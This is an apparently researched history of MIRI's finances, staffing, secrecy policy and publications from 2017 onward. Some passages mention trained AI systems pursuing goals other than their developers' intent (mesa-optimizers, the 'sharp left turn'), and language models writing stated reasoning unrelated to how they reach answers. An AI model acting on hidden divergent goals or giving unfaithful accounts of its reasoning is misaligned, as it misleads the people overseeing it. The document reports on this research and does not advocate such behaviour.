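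The most ambitious theme was the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train modern machine-learning systems. Gradient descent repeatedly measures a model's errors and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce them. It can produce a system that performs well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted a method that would apply as widely but produce systems people could understand and direct, though it did not expect the method to match gradient descent on speed or efficiency.

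The second theme was to build parts of a thinking system whose workings people could recognise as thinking. Early AI programs had this quality to some extent because programmers wrote their rules by hand, but MIRI did not want to return to hand-written rules. The third theme was to experiment on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into software.

Soares explained the underlying worry by comparing AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but the brains it produced pursue goals that only roughly match that standard, which is why people use birth control. He feared that training a powerful AI system by gradient descent might likewise produce a system whose goals differed from the ones its developers had trained it for.

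The new work differed from agent foundations more in method than in aim. Agent foundations researchers mostly proved theorems, while the new teams ran experiments in code and often used type theory to reason about their programs. Both were meant to produce what Soares called "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which confused him at 10, as it had confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he had learned the clearer concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

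Soares told readers that if logical induction did not excite them, the new research probably wouldn't either. He also expected most outsiders to see no practical use in it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors had doubted that agent foundations research would help if deep learning soon led to transformative AI. The same doubt applied to a project meant to replace deep learning's basic method.

While working on the new projects, Soares found what he said was a solution to the original tiling agents problem. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", which would have given outsiders something to check. MIRI still called the paper forthcoming in its review of 2018, and did not list it among its highlights for 2019 or 2020.

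### The case for keeping results private

Under nondisclosure by default, MIRI released a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. The policy covered most of MIRI's research, including much of the work outside the new directions.

One of several reasons Soares gave for keeping research private was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared two advances in mathematics. Interval arithmetic records a number as a range, so the square root of 2 might be "between 1.414 and 1.415". This keeps track of rounding errors but does not make calculations faster, and a similar alignment result would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, helped researchers invent machine learning, though nobody could have used it alone to make a program recognise cats. Soares thought it was very hard to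 tell in advance which kind of result MIRI would find.

He conceded that this danger mattered less if advanced AI was close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI came soon.

He also thought the fear of helping the wrong people was slowing research. Some researchers, himself included, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussion would stay private, researchers reported thinking more freely. These reports are first-hand, but they come from people who already believed in the policy, and MIRI did not publish any comparison of what researchers produced at the retreats and elsewhere.

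Finally, writing for outsiders took time, and Soares thought they got little from MIRI's early ideas. He compared these ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations.

Soares argued that MIRI's results were of little practical use and also that they might be dangerous. Both can be true, since an idea with no use today might lead to something powerful in ten years. But keeping the research private was more certain to save time on writing than to prevent harm.

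Shlegeris, who divided his time about equally between technical work and recruiting, answered questions from the public in November 2019. He described his share of the private research as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing programs related to it. He warned that he could not answer many questions because the work was not public.

### How donors could judge work they could not see

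The most direct objection came from a longtime MIRI donor who reviewed AI safety charities each year. In December 2018 he wrote that he could not in good faith donate that year because MIRI disclosed so little. He also mentioned its large budget and reserves.

He accepted that some safety research might have to stay secret, and that refusing to fund it would push researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. But a charity might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, or because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. Outside donors could not tell these cases apart. He suggested that MIRI let a few large donors read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else, but he knew of no such arrangement.

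MIRI largely conceded the point. Soares had listed harder fundraising among the policy's drawbacks, since donors would be less able to tell whether the work deserved support. He said MIRI would try hard to offset the damage to recruitment but would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full. He added that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it now seemed workable partly because money was less of a constraint. The gifts of 2017 and 2018 had eased that constraint.

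Others defended the policy for different reasons. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Ben Pace said he thought it was sensible because it helped researchers focus. A researcher who was funded by MIRI but published most of their own work argued that donors could still judge MIRI by its public output, whether or not it also had unpublished work. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks secrecy should rule out a donation, but the standard would have been harsh for MIRI because most of its effort was going into research it kept private.

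Another commenter pointed out that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Open Philanthropy was the main exception, and its experience is an argument for openness, because one of its two main reasons for giving more in 2017 was a reviewer's enthusiasm for logical induction, which MIRI had published. The same commenter relied heavily on MIRI's yearly reports on its own progress and worried about learning years later that the research had long been hopeless.

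By MIRI's counts, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $3.7 million in 2018 and about $2.0 million in 2020 up to 21 December. That is a fall of almost half, or about a quarter without the $1.02 million ether gift of 2018. Keeping research private may have contributed, but MIRI also held no formal fundraiser in late 2020, when it told supporters that it would make its case once its plans were firmer. Gifts in the last days of December 2020, which the count leaves out, may have narrowed the gap.

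### Thirty staff at the end of 2019

MIRI had 30 staff in December 2019, according to Bourgon, not counting AI Impacts, which had its own funding. MIRI (2019) counted 20 people on the research team, including a recruit due to start in February 2020. So 19 of the 30 were researchers or engineers, one of them on a six-month trial, and the other 11 presumably worked in operations.

That month, MIRI said in its fundraising post that its research team had grown by eight since the end of 2017, and Bourgon said that eight staff had joined in 2019 alone. MIRI had counted three new research staff in 2018, which leaves five for 2019. The simplest explanation for the difference between five and eight is that Bourgon was counting all staff and the other three joined operations. But the fundraising post appears to give net growth, so more than five of the eight could have been researchers if some replaced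 researchers who had left.

The new research staff included Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI intern; Jeremy Schlatter, a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI; and Rafe Kennedy, who had studied physics and philosophy. Seraphina Nix was due to join in February. MIRI usually found its hires and trial candidates through its workshops for computer scientists. It ran eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. It expected to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

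### Spending of $6.05 million, then $7.72 million

MIRI spent more than it had forecast in both years.

| Year | Original forecast ($M) | Forecast range ($M) | December estimate ($M) | Form 990 ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.8 | 4.4–5.5 | About 6 | 6.05 |
| 2020 | 6.8 | 6.4–7.4 | Slightly above 7.4 | 7.72 |

Spending in 2019 was 26% above the original forecast. Bourgon attributed most of the growth in spending since 2017 to the staff doubling in size. MIRI had raised its internal estimate early in 2019, so it expected the overrun.

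MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) attributes most of the 2020 overrun to the pandemic. MIRI paid to move staff out of Berkeley in March and to take precautions against infection. The filing's total is about $0.3 million higher than the post's estimate. MIRI made that estimate only ten days before the end of the year, so the gap probably reflects accounting methods more than late spending.

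Salaries made up 53% of spending in each year from 2018 to 2020, according to ProPublica's figures for executive and other salaries. They rose from $1.94 million in 2018 to $3.21 million in 2019 and $4.11 million in 2020. These figures exclude some staff costs, such as payroll taxes, and all payments to contractors. MIRI budgeted $6.8 million for 2020, including about $5.5 million (80%) for personnel, a broader category that also covers contractors and interns. It budgeted another $0.8 million for office and administrative costs, just over half of it for rent.

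Hiring in 2019 also raised the wage bill for 2020. Bourgon said the eight people who joined in 2019 arrived around the middle of the year on average, so MIRI paid them for roughly half of it. If nobody else came or went, the 30 staff did about 26 years of work in 2019 and 30 in 2020. At the average pay for 2019, the four extra years would have cost about $0.5 million, a little over half of the $0.9 million rise in total pay. The rest would have come from further hiring or higher salaries.

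Executives accounted for almost none of the increase, since their combined pay was about $420,000 in both years. Kmett alone earned $428,513 in 2019, nearly three times Yudkowsky's $147,697.

In December 2019 MIRI tried to raise $1 million, which it said would leave it with 1.25 to 1.5 years of spending in reserve. Its Form 990 does not list the fundraiser's donations separately, but total contributions in 2019 fell 18% to $4.55 million, $1.5 million less than MIRI spent. Net assets fell by only $0.29 million, to $8.62 million, mainly because MIRI's investments gained value. The year-end total equaled 1.27 years of spending at the rate MIRI forecast for 2020, just above the low end of the range it wanted.

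In 2020 MIRI's income caught up with its costs. By late December, it counted $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. The Open Philanthropy figure is $0.53 million below the $4.91 million estimated earlier from the grant announcements, so MIRI probably received part of the 2019 grant in a different year.

### What MIRI published

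From 2017 to 2020, MIRI kept publishing some agent foundations research and other theory, though it warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

| Year | Work | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | *Functional Decision Theory* | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| 2017 | *Cheating Death in Damascus* | Soares and Ben Levinstein, an outside philosopher |
| 2018 | *Embedded Agency* | Garrabrant and Demski |
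| 2019 | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant |
| 2019 | *Thoughts on Human Models* | Garrabrant and Kumar, a MIRI research associate who worked at DeepMind |
| 2020 | *Cartesian Frames* | Garrabrant |
| 2020 | Infra-Bayesianism | Kosoy, a research associate, and Alex Appel |
| 2020 | *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* | Hubinger |

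The two decision theory papers are about how to act when somebody can predict your choice. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or with a second box that always holds $1,000. An accurate predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Under causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, you should take both boxes because the money is already in place. Under functional decision theory, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of you. You would then take only the closed box and usually leave with $1 million.

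*The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had accepted a lightly edited version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* by the end of 2019. But Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who works on decision theory, said that proposals of this kind still lacked the precision of the established theories.

*Embedded Agency* explains what goes wrong when theorists treat an agent as separate from its surroundings, like a person playing a video game. A real agent is smaller than the world it has to understand, must reason about itself, and has parts that may work against one another. The text mainly introduces problems MIRI had studied for years, and it gave newcomers a clearer account of how those problems are related.

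*Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. It explains how that goal might differ from the one the developers trained for, and what might make such systems more likely. Garrabrant considered the paper as important as *Embedded Agency* for explaining the difficulties of alignment, and MIRI was very pleased with the research it prompted elsewhere.

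Garrabrant was the only one of the five on MIRI's research staff. Hubinger was an intern when he worked on the paper, and van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse were outside collaborators. MIRI deserves some of the credit because it had brought Hubinger in and later hired him, but the paper is a poor measure of what MIRI got from its much larger payroll.

Other public results were narrower. Eisenstat found a way for a reasoner using ordinary probability theory to prevent someone from pushing its confidence in a claim up and down at will by choosing which theorems to show it. This weakness had helped motivate logical induction. Eisenstat also solved a version of the tiling problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. MIRI called the results in its 2018 list interesting "though not groundbreaking". Garrabrant's ratings for that year were below his predictions in three of five areas and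 matched them in the other two.

MIRI considered *Cartesian Frames* and infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of 2020. Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* starts with a table whose rows are things an agent might do and whose columns are things the environment might do. Each cell is the world that results. Because people can draw up different tables for the same situation, they can study the boundary between agent and environment instead of assuming it.

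Infra-Bayesianism deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses don't include the true state of the world. Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe only part of the world, such as "every second digit is zero". The reasoner then plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows. Kosoy thought this would extend the mathematics of learning to many problems that had seemed beyond it.

Hubinger's paper was closer to mainstream machine learning. He compared eleven plans for building safe AI, asking whether each gave the system the right goal, whether the trained system would adopt that goal, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones.

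Some papers from these years reported older work. Critch's 2019 paper, for example, presented his earlier result on cooperation between programs. MIRI announced the paper belatedly in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

### The new directions fall short

In December 2019 Soares reported that progress on the private research had been steady but slower than expected. He was disappointed at how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion. His one example of progress was the discovery that order theory, the mathematics of ranking things, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He still expected more exciting results "before too long".

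A year later, he said that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. One reason for giving up was that he thought the research was moving too slowly to be ready before someone built an AI system with general human-level abilities.

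Bourgon wrote that many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. MIRI scaled the work back but did not abandon it. Its leaders remained pessimistic about most other groups' approaches and so did not plan to join them. They considered housing several different projects, committing to a new approach, or reusing some of the theory in another form.

The pandemic may have brought forward MIRI's decision to consider leaving Berkeley for good. Many of its researchers had spent the year living and working together in fairly rural places, and MIRI thought they had tested their ideas faster and changed course more readily there.

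The admission supports part of the donor's objection, because at least some of the private work had little success and donors could not have seen this for themselves. But MIRI told them within about two years of announcing the research, before it had a new plan to offer, which makes it less likely that the secrecy was meant to hide failure. Outsiders still could not judge which of Soares's three explanations was right, because MIRI had not released the technical details.

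Some of the staff on these projects left MIRI, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to different experiments. MIRI did not name those who were leaving, but its filings list its best-paid employees each year. Schlatter earned $179,933 in 2020 and Blake Jones earned $171,089. Neither is on the 2021 list, although the lowest-paid employee on it earned only $143,881. They probably left before the end of 2021, though a cut in hours or pay could also explain their absence. Kmett was still the highest-paid employee in 2021 but was not on the 2022 list.

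## 2021–2023: record gifts while research was cut back

In 2020, MIRI told supporters that its main private research project had largely failed. The next year, it received its two largest gifts from individuals up to that time. The larger was 3,001 MKR from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. MKR is a token whose holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a currency designed to keep a steady value.

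MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,200 each. The donor allowed it to spend at most $2.5 million of the money in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5.59 million became available in 2025.

The same donor had given roughly $1 million in ether in 2017 or 2018, which brings the donor's total to about $16.6 million, more than Open Philanthropy's $14.76 million.

The other gift was 1,050 ether from Buterin, worth $4,378,159. MIRI called it a surprise and mentioned no limit on when it could spend the money.

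MIRI seems to have sold nearly all of this cryptocurrency within the year. At the end of 2021 it held only about $127,000 in "other securities", the line where it listed its coins, so it had little to lose when cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022.

### Why $25.6 million of revenue was not $25.6 million to spend

MIRI's contributions in 2021 totaled $25.77 million. Subtracting the two gifts leaves about $5.8 million from everyone else, but the true figure is probably closer to $5.3 million because MIRI appears to have recorded the MKR at more than it sold for.

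The tokens' price probably fell by about 3% between the day of the gift and the sale. MIRI reported a balance of $11,085,297 in time-restricted gifts at the end of 2022, by which time it could have released two yearly amounts of $2.5 million. Adding those back gives an original value of $16,085,297, which is $492,468 more than the tokens sold for. MIRI reported nearly the same amount, $495,133, as a loss on asset sales that year.

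Non-cash gifts totaled $20,584,938, according to Intellispect, a website that republishes charity filings. The MKR at the higher value and Buterin's ether account for all but about $121,000 of that, so the total is also consistent with the higher value.

| Part of 2021 revenue | Amount ($M) | When MIRI could spend it |
|---|---|---|
| MKR gift, at its probable recorded value | 16.09 | 2.5 in 2021, the rest from 2022 to 2025 |
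| Buterin's ether | 4.38 | At any time |
| Second half of Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant (estimate) | 3.85 | Intended for 2021 |
| Other contributions | 1.46 | Mostly at any time |
| Investment and programme income | 0.28 | At any time |
| Loss on asset sales | −0.50 | – |
| Total | 25.56 | |

MIRI therefore could not spend more than half of the year's revenue until 2022 or later. About $12.0 million was available in 2021, and MIRI spent $6.81 million, leaving $5.2 million, only slightly more than Buterin's gift. Without the two cryptocurrency gifts, revenue would have been about $5.6 million and MIRI would have run a deficit.

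The Open Philanthropy line is the least certain because it is based on the assumption that MIRI recorded half of the 2020 grant in 2021. If MIRI recorded less, the other contributions must have been larger.

Only some of the smaller donors can be identified. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, provided $221,000 for AI Impacts. Jaan Tallinn gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2021, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that tracks such grants. Other money came through organisations that pass on gifts from their clients, so the original donors aren't named. This included $135,877 from the American Online Giving Foundation and $100,000 from a Morgan Stanley fund.

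### Two years without a fundraiser

Contributions fell to $1.60 million in 2022 and $1.20 million in 2023, MIRI's lowest total since 2012. The 2023 total overstates support for MIRI's own work, because $921,000 of it was restricted, apparently all for AI Impacts.

The restricted balances make it fairly clear that MIRI received $921,000 for AI Impacts in 2023. MIRI released $3,493,445 from restriction that year, of which $2.5 million was the yearly share of the MKR gift. If it spent the remaining $993,445 on AI Impacts and received $921,000 for it, the AI Impacts balance would have fallen by $72,445. This matches the actual fall, from $489,315 to $416,870. MIRI therefore raised only about $280,000 for everything else, less than a quarter of what it raised in 2014.

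MIRI held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. MIRI (2024) explained that it did not need one because of the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research plans. At the end of 2021, its unrestricted funds alone would have covered almost three years of spending at the 2022 rate, more than the two years it generally aimed for.

Open Philanthropy gave no new general support from 2021 to 2023. In mid-2024 MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed $14,758,050 from Open Philanthropy, which is within $2,000 of the total of its awards up to 2020. Open Philanthropy may have lost interest, or MIRI may have had no reason to apply because it had $20 million or more in the bank.

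With so little coming in, MIRI lived on its reserves.

| $ million | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets at start of year | 29.61 | 23.76 |
| Revenue | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Expenses | −5.33 | −6.88 |
| Unrealised investment gain or loss | −2.43 | +0.91 |
| Net assets at end of year | 23.76 | 19.66 |

(The 2023 column is out by $0.01 million because of small differences between the tax filing and the audited accounts.)

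Net assets fell by $9.95 million over the two years. About 85% of the fall came from MIRI spending more than its revenue, and the rest came from investment losses. MIRI's investments lost about a fifth of their value in 2022 but recovered more than a third of that loss in 2023. The losses were limited because MIRI had started 2022 with $17.2 million in cash and only $12.0 million in investments.

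### A smaller programme with a similar payroll

MIRI's spending fell by 12% in 2021 and by 22% in 2022. Rent and other occupancy costs fell by $805,000 in 2022, from $1.07 million to $269,000, which made up 55% of that year's reduction.

MIRI probably gave up a large lease. Its security deposits fell from $154,000 to $20,000 during 2022, and it began using donated office space. Its occupancy costs in 2021 were also unusually high, at more than double its 2020 rent budget. Housing researchers outside Berkeley while it considered a permanent move may have added to them.

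Salaries fell by $437,000, or 11%, between 2021 and 2022, and a drop in Kmett's pay can account for all of it. He earned $599,902 in 2021, about 15% of MIRI's total pay. In 2022 he was not among the five highest-paid employees below officer level, the fifth of whom earned $149,922, so his pay from MIRI must have dropped by at least $449,980. Everyone else's combined pay rose slightly.

The number of employees also barely changed. MIRI's filings list 31 for 2021 and, according to Intellispect, 32 for 2022. But these counts include part-year staff, so they can fail to show turnover. MIRI (2025) later said its team was largest in 2020. The wage bill could have stayed steady with a smaller team if pay per person rose, as it did for several people who stayed. Fallenstein, for example, earned $143,881 in 2021 and $207,903 in 2022.

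Total pay rose again in 2023, by $583,000. About two thirds of the increase went to Yudkowsky, whose pay rose from $188,233 to $573,477. The increase is therefore poor evidence that MIRI was rebuilding its research staff, although it did hire for a new machine learning team.

### Finite factored sets and other research

MIRI reported that in 2021 it was winding down the research directions it had started in 2017 while continuing its main research agenda. It named two significant publications, *Finite Factored Sets* and *Cartesian Frames*. It had already listed *Cartesian Frames* among its best results of 2020, so adding up the work in each year's report would count that paper twice.

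*Finite Factored Sets* is Garrabrant's theory of inferring the order of events from statistics. It is an alternative to the standard approach of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which represents variables as points joined by arrows from causes to effects. With only two variables and no further assumptions, Pearl's method cannot determine from a correlation which way the arrow points. Garrabrant's theory sometimes can, because it also uses new variables built from the original two.

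Suppose someone sends "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time over a line that reverses one message in ten at random. An observer sees a table of paired messages but doesn't know which column was sent and which was received. The columns are correlated, but that alone doesn't show which is which. The observer can then define a third variable, whether the two entries disagree, and calculate how often that happens for each entry.

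| Entry | Chance that the other column disagrees |
|---|---|
| "Yes" in the sent column | 10% |
| "No" in the sent column | 10% |
| "Yes" in the received column | About 1% |
| "No" in the received column | 50% |

Disagreement is independent of the sent column but strongly related to the received column. The natural explanation is that the message and the noise arose independently and together produced the received message.

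Garrabrant's theory makes this exact by describing every possible outcome as a combination of independent basic choices, which he calls factors. In the example, one factor is the message sent and the other is whether the line reverses it. Each variable has a "history", the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are always independent if their histories share no factors, and one variable comes before another if the other's history contains all of its factors and at least one more. The sent message's history contains only the first factor and the received message's history contains both, so the sent message comes first.

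The method has to assume that an observed independence reflects the underlying structure rather than a numerical coincidence. Pearl's approach needs a similar assumption. The work was still agent foundations, because an agent inside the world has to decide which events it can affect, and that depends on the order of events.

The Visible Thoughts Project, which MIRI announced in late 2021, was much closer to the AI systems of the time. It aimed to train language models to write out "visible thoughts" along with their answers, so that people could understand the models better. MIRI offered bounties for help creating the training data. Readable thoughts would not by themselves show that a system was safe, because a model might write down reasons that had little to do with how it reached its answer. MIRI expanded the project in 2022 and was still working on it in 2023.

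MIRI also started a machine-learning team in 2022 to work on a research agenda sponsored by Soares. Vivek Hebbar led the team in 2023, according to Cause IQ, a database of US charities. That year's filing also lists Peter Barnett, another research fellow, among MIRI's best-paid staff. The core alignment researchers continued their existing work, while MIRI's research leaders kept looking for a new direction they considered promising, as they had since the end of 2020. MIRI did not announce in its 2022 or 2023 filing that they had found one.

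### From essays to a communications team

As MIRI scaled back its research plans, its leaders spent more time explaining why they thought the problem was so hard. In 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations between Yudkowsky and other people working on AI risk, and its researchers appeared on podcasts.

Its main essays of 2022 were more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. In an essay on what he called the "sharp left turn", Soares argued that an AI system's abilities might suddenly extend to many new kinds of task while the training that had kept its behaviour acceptable failed to carry over. A third, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, described what a project would need to build advanced AI responsibly.

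Outsiders learned much more about what MIRI's leaders believed from these texts than from the private research of 2017–2020. But the texts were arguments about risk, so outsiders couldn't use them to judge whether that research was good.

In 2023 MIRI began to address politicians and the general public. Yudkowsky wrote an opinion article for *Time* magazine, and MIRI took part in the US Senate's eighth AI Insight Forum, one of a series of meetings between senators and outside experts. MIRI also recruited a communications team and gave $200,000 to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

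MIRI said it made the change because alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent a disaster. It now thought that human extinction was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI. On that view, another year of agent foundations research would do little good unless somebody also delayed the most advanced AI.

### How much still paid for alignment research

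The audited accounts divide MIRI's costs by purpose. The 2024 column comes from MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report* (2025). All three totals differ slightly from those in MIRI's tax filings.

| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.58 | 5.10 | 3.25 |
| Outreach | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.76 |
| Management and general | 1.45 | 0.89 | 1.45 |
| Fundraising | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
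| Total | 5.36 | 7.10 | 6.48 |

MIRI's research spending rose by $1.52 million in 2023, the year it began to turn away from research. Just under a third of the increase came from a change in how MIRI allocated staff benefits and rent. It charged $288,000 of benefits and $220,000 of rent to research in 2023, whereas in 2022 it had counted almost all such costs as management expenses.

The 2023 figure also seems to include AI Impacts, which did not try to solve alignment. If MIRI counted all $993,000 of that project's costs as research, about $4.1 million, or 58% of its total spending, went to its own research. That would still be more than the $3.66 million MIRI spent on all its activities in 2018.

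Even $4.1 million probably overstates what MIRI spent on alignment research. It covered the core researchers, Hebbar's team and the Visible Thoughts Project, but also some of the research leaders' time writing for a wider audience. MIRI described that writing under both research and outreach in its 2023 filing. The small outreach total for 2022 also suggests that MIRI counted much of the work on that year's essays as research.

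MIRI cut back its alignment research from 2021 to 2023 but did not come close to ending it. It dropped most of the 2017 projects and with them its plan to keep adding engineers, but more than half of its spending in 2023 may still have gone to alignment. The larger fall in research spending came in 2024.

### Who paid for 2013–2023

Open Philanthropy and donors of cryptocurrency supplied almost two thirds of MIRI's revenue over the eleven years.

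| Source | Amount ($M) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's awards | 14.76 | 24% |
| The two cryptocurrency gifts of 2021, at sale price for MKR | 19.97 | 33% |
| Five large cryptocurrency gifts and matches, 2017–2018 | 3.46 | 6% |
| McCaleb's Ripple, 2013–2014 | 0.63 | 1% |
| Everything else, including investment income | 21.6 | 36% |
| Total | 60.4 | |

MIRI received at least $24.1 million in cryptocurrency gifts, 83% of it in a single year. The true total is somewhat higher, because the table includes only gifts whose size MIRI or the press reported. MIRI's percentages for 2017 and 2018 imply a few hundred thousand dollars more. MIRI also held $126,085 in Stellar lumens, another cryptocurrency, which may have come from a gift not in the table.

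The anonymous MKR donor, Open Philanthropy and Buterin together gave about $36.8 million, or 61% of revenue. MIRI credits Buterin with $5.41 million in all. The next largest supporters were the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which MIRI credited with $1.10 million, and Tallinn, with $1.09 million. Tallinn's figure includes gifts from before 2013 but may leave out some of the money he gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which MIRI lists separately in a later version of its donor list.

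These shares measure what MIRI received, so they are a poor guide to which donations paid for its work. The donor's yearly limits let MIRI spend at most $7.5 million of the MKR money by the end of 2023, leaving at least $8.1 million unspent. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money was for use by the end of 2021, so it mattered more to the growth of 2017–2020 than its 24% share suggests. The 2021 gifts came after that growth and mainly let MIRI keep its staff and look for a new strategy without having to persuade donors to pay for one.

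### After 2023

MIRI spent about $6.5 million in 2024, roughly $0.9 million more than it had projected late that year. In December 2025, its first fundraiser since 2019 raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That included $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Early in 2026, Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. By then MIRI was raising money mainly to warn the public about superintelligent AI and to help governments stop its development, and supported only "a small amount" of its own alignment research.

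## Whether research output followed spending and staff

In its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (December 2017), MIRI told donors that the extra money it could use well would rise roughly in line with the number of research staff it added. Over the next two years its research team grew from about 11 people to 19 and its annual spending almost tripled. But its publication list has only five papers for those two years, fewer than half as many as for 2014 alone, when it had at most three researchers.

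### The count of papers

MIRI's online publication list is grouped by year. The table counts each entry under the year MIRI lists it, usually the year the work first appeared. The list puts 2020 and 2021 under one heading, so the table separates those entries by their individual dates.

The column for technical papers excludes papers on forecasting, strategy, ethics and other subjects outside the mathematics and design of safe AI, as well as one bibliography and the abridged version of *Logical Induction*. It includes papers by research associates and other outsiders if MIRI lists them. Spending per researcher is the year's spending divided by the average of the team's size at the start and end of the year.

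| Year | Spending ($M) | Research staff at year end | Spending per researcher | All listed papers | Technical papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.70 | 1 | – | 22 | 11 |
| 2014 | 0.95 | 3 | $470,000 | 17 | 12 |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 6 | $370,000 | 14 | 11 |
| 2016 | 1.76 | 7 | $270,000 | 12 | 11 |
| 2017 | 2.12 | About 11 | $240,000 | 7 | 6 |
| 2018 | 3.66 | About 14 | $290,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 2019 | 6.05 | 19 | $370,000 | 3 | 3 |
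| 2020 | 7.72 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 6.81 | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 5.33 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6.88 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The number of technical papers stayed at 11 or 12 a year from 2013 to 2016, while spending rose to two and a half times its 2013 level. The total number of papers fell because MIRI was winding down its work on strategy and forecasting. Deciding which papers are technical takes some judgement, but the counts used here for 2013 and 2014 are close to MIRI's own.

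The number of papers stayed flat, but the work became somewhat more substantial. At least six of the 2013 papers were notes of five pages or fewer, while *Logical Induction* was more than 120 pages long.

Many papers also appeared a year or more after the research. In his review of 2015, Malo Bourgon listed the papers that reported older work and the results from that year that were not yet published. By his account, six of the 11 technical papers listed under 2015 were based on earlier research. Nine of the 11 listed under 2016 reported research from 2015, although Kosoy's work on one of them continued into 2016. The other two were *Logical Induction* and the machine-learning agenda. The high count for 2016 was therefore partly a backlog, which makes the drop in 2017 look sharper than the change in the research.

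Two later papers were similarly delayed. MIRI lists *Embedded Agency* under 2019, but Demski and Garrabrant based it on slides and blog posts from 2018, according to *Revisions*, MIRI's record of changes to its papers. *Cartesian Frames* appeared as a series of posts in 2020 and as a paper in 2021. Dating both papers a year earlier would give three papers for 2018, two each for 2019 and 2020, and one for 2021.

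The larger problem is that the list leaves out most blog posts. In its review of 2018, MIRI named about 30 technical write-ups, nearly all of them posts. For 2020 the list has one paper, by Hubinger, and nothing on infra-Bayesianism, which MIRI considered some of its best public work that year. The list therefore overstates how far public research fell after 2016. But MIRI's researchers had already been writing posts for its technical forum since 2015. Without a consistent yearly count of posts, there is no way to tell how much of the missing output had moved to blogs.

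### What the spending figures can show

Spending per researcher fell by about half between 2014 and 2017, then rose by more than half by 2019. The early decline is uncertain because the team was so small. Fallenstein and Soares joined in April 2014, so counting only the months they worked would give a team of about 2.5 and lower the 2014 figure to $380,000. For 2013, the calculation would be based on one researcher and another who left during the year.

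The later rise in spending per researcher is more reliable. Total pay for all staff, divided by the number of researchers, went from about $130,000 in 2017 to $195,000 in 2019. This accounts for half of the increase, and the rest went on things such as offices, workshops and contractors.

These figures divide the cost of the whole institute by only part of its staff, so they don't show what it cost to employ one researcher. In late 2019, for example, a commenter on an online forum divided $6 million by 18 staff and thought the result, about $333,000 each, was high. MIRI answered that it had 30 staff, which lowers the figure to about $200,000 each.

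There is no count of research staff for the end of any year from 2020 to 2023. The tax filings name only officers and the best-paid employees, so they don't provide one. If the team averaged 20 people in 2020, spending per researcher was about $390,000, but some staff were leaving by the end of that year.

Spending per technical paper is an even more misleading measure. It rose from about $160,000 in 2016 to $1.8 million in 2018, but by 2018 most of the money went to work that MIRI did not intend to publish.

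### How MIRI scored its own progress

MIRI scored its progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), the only measure it repeated over several years. The table gives each score with MIRI's prediction in brackets. MIRI's early reviews used words instead of numbers, and the table converts these to the same scale.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 2 (3) |
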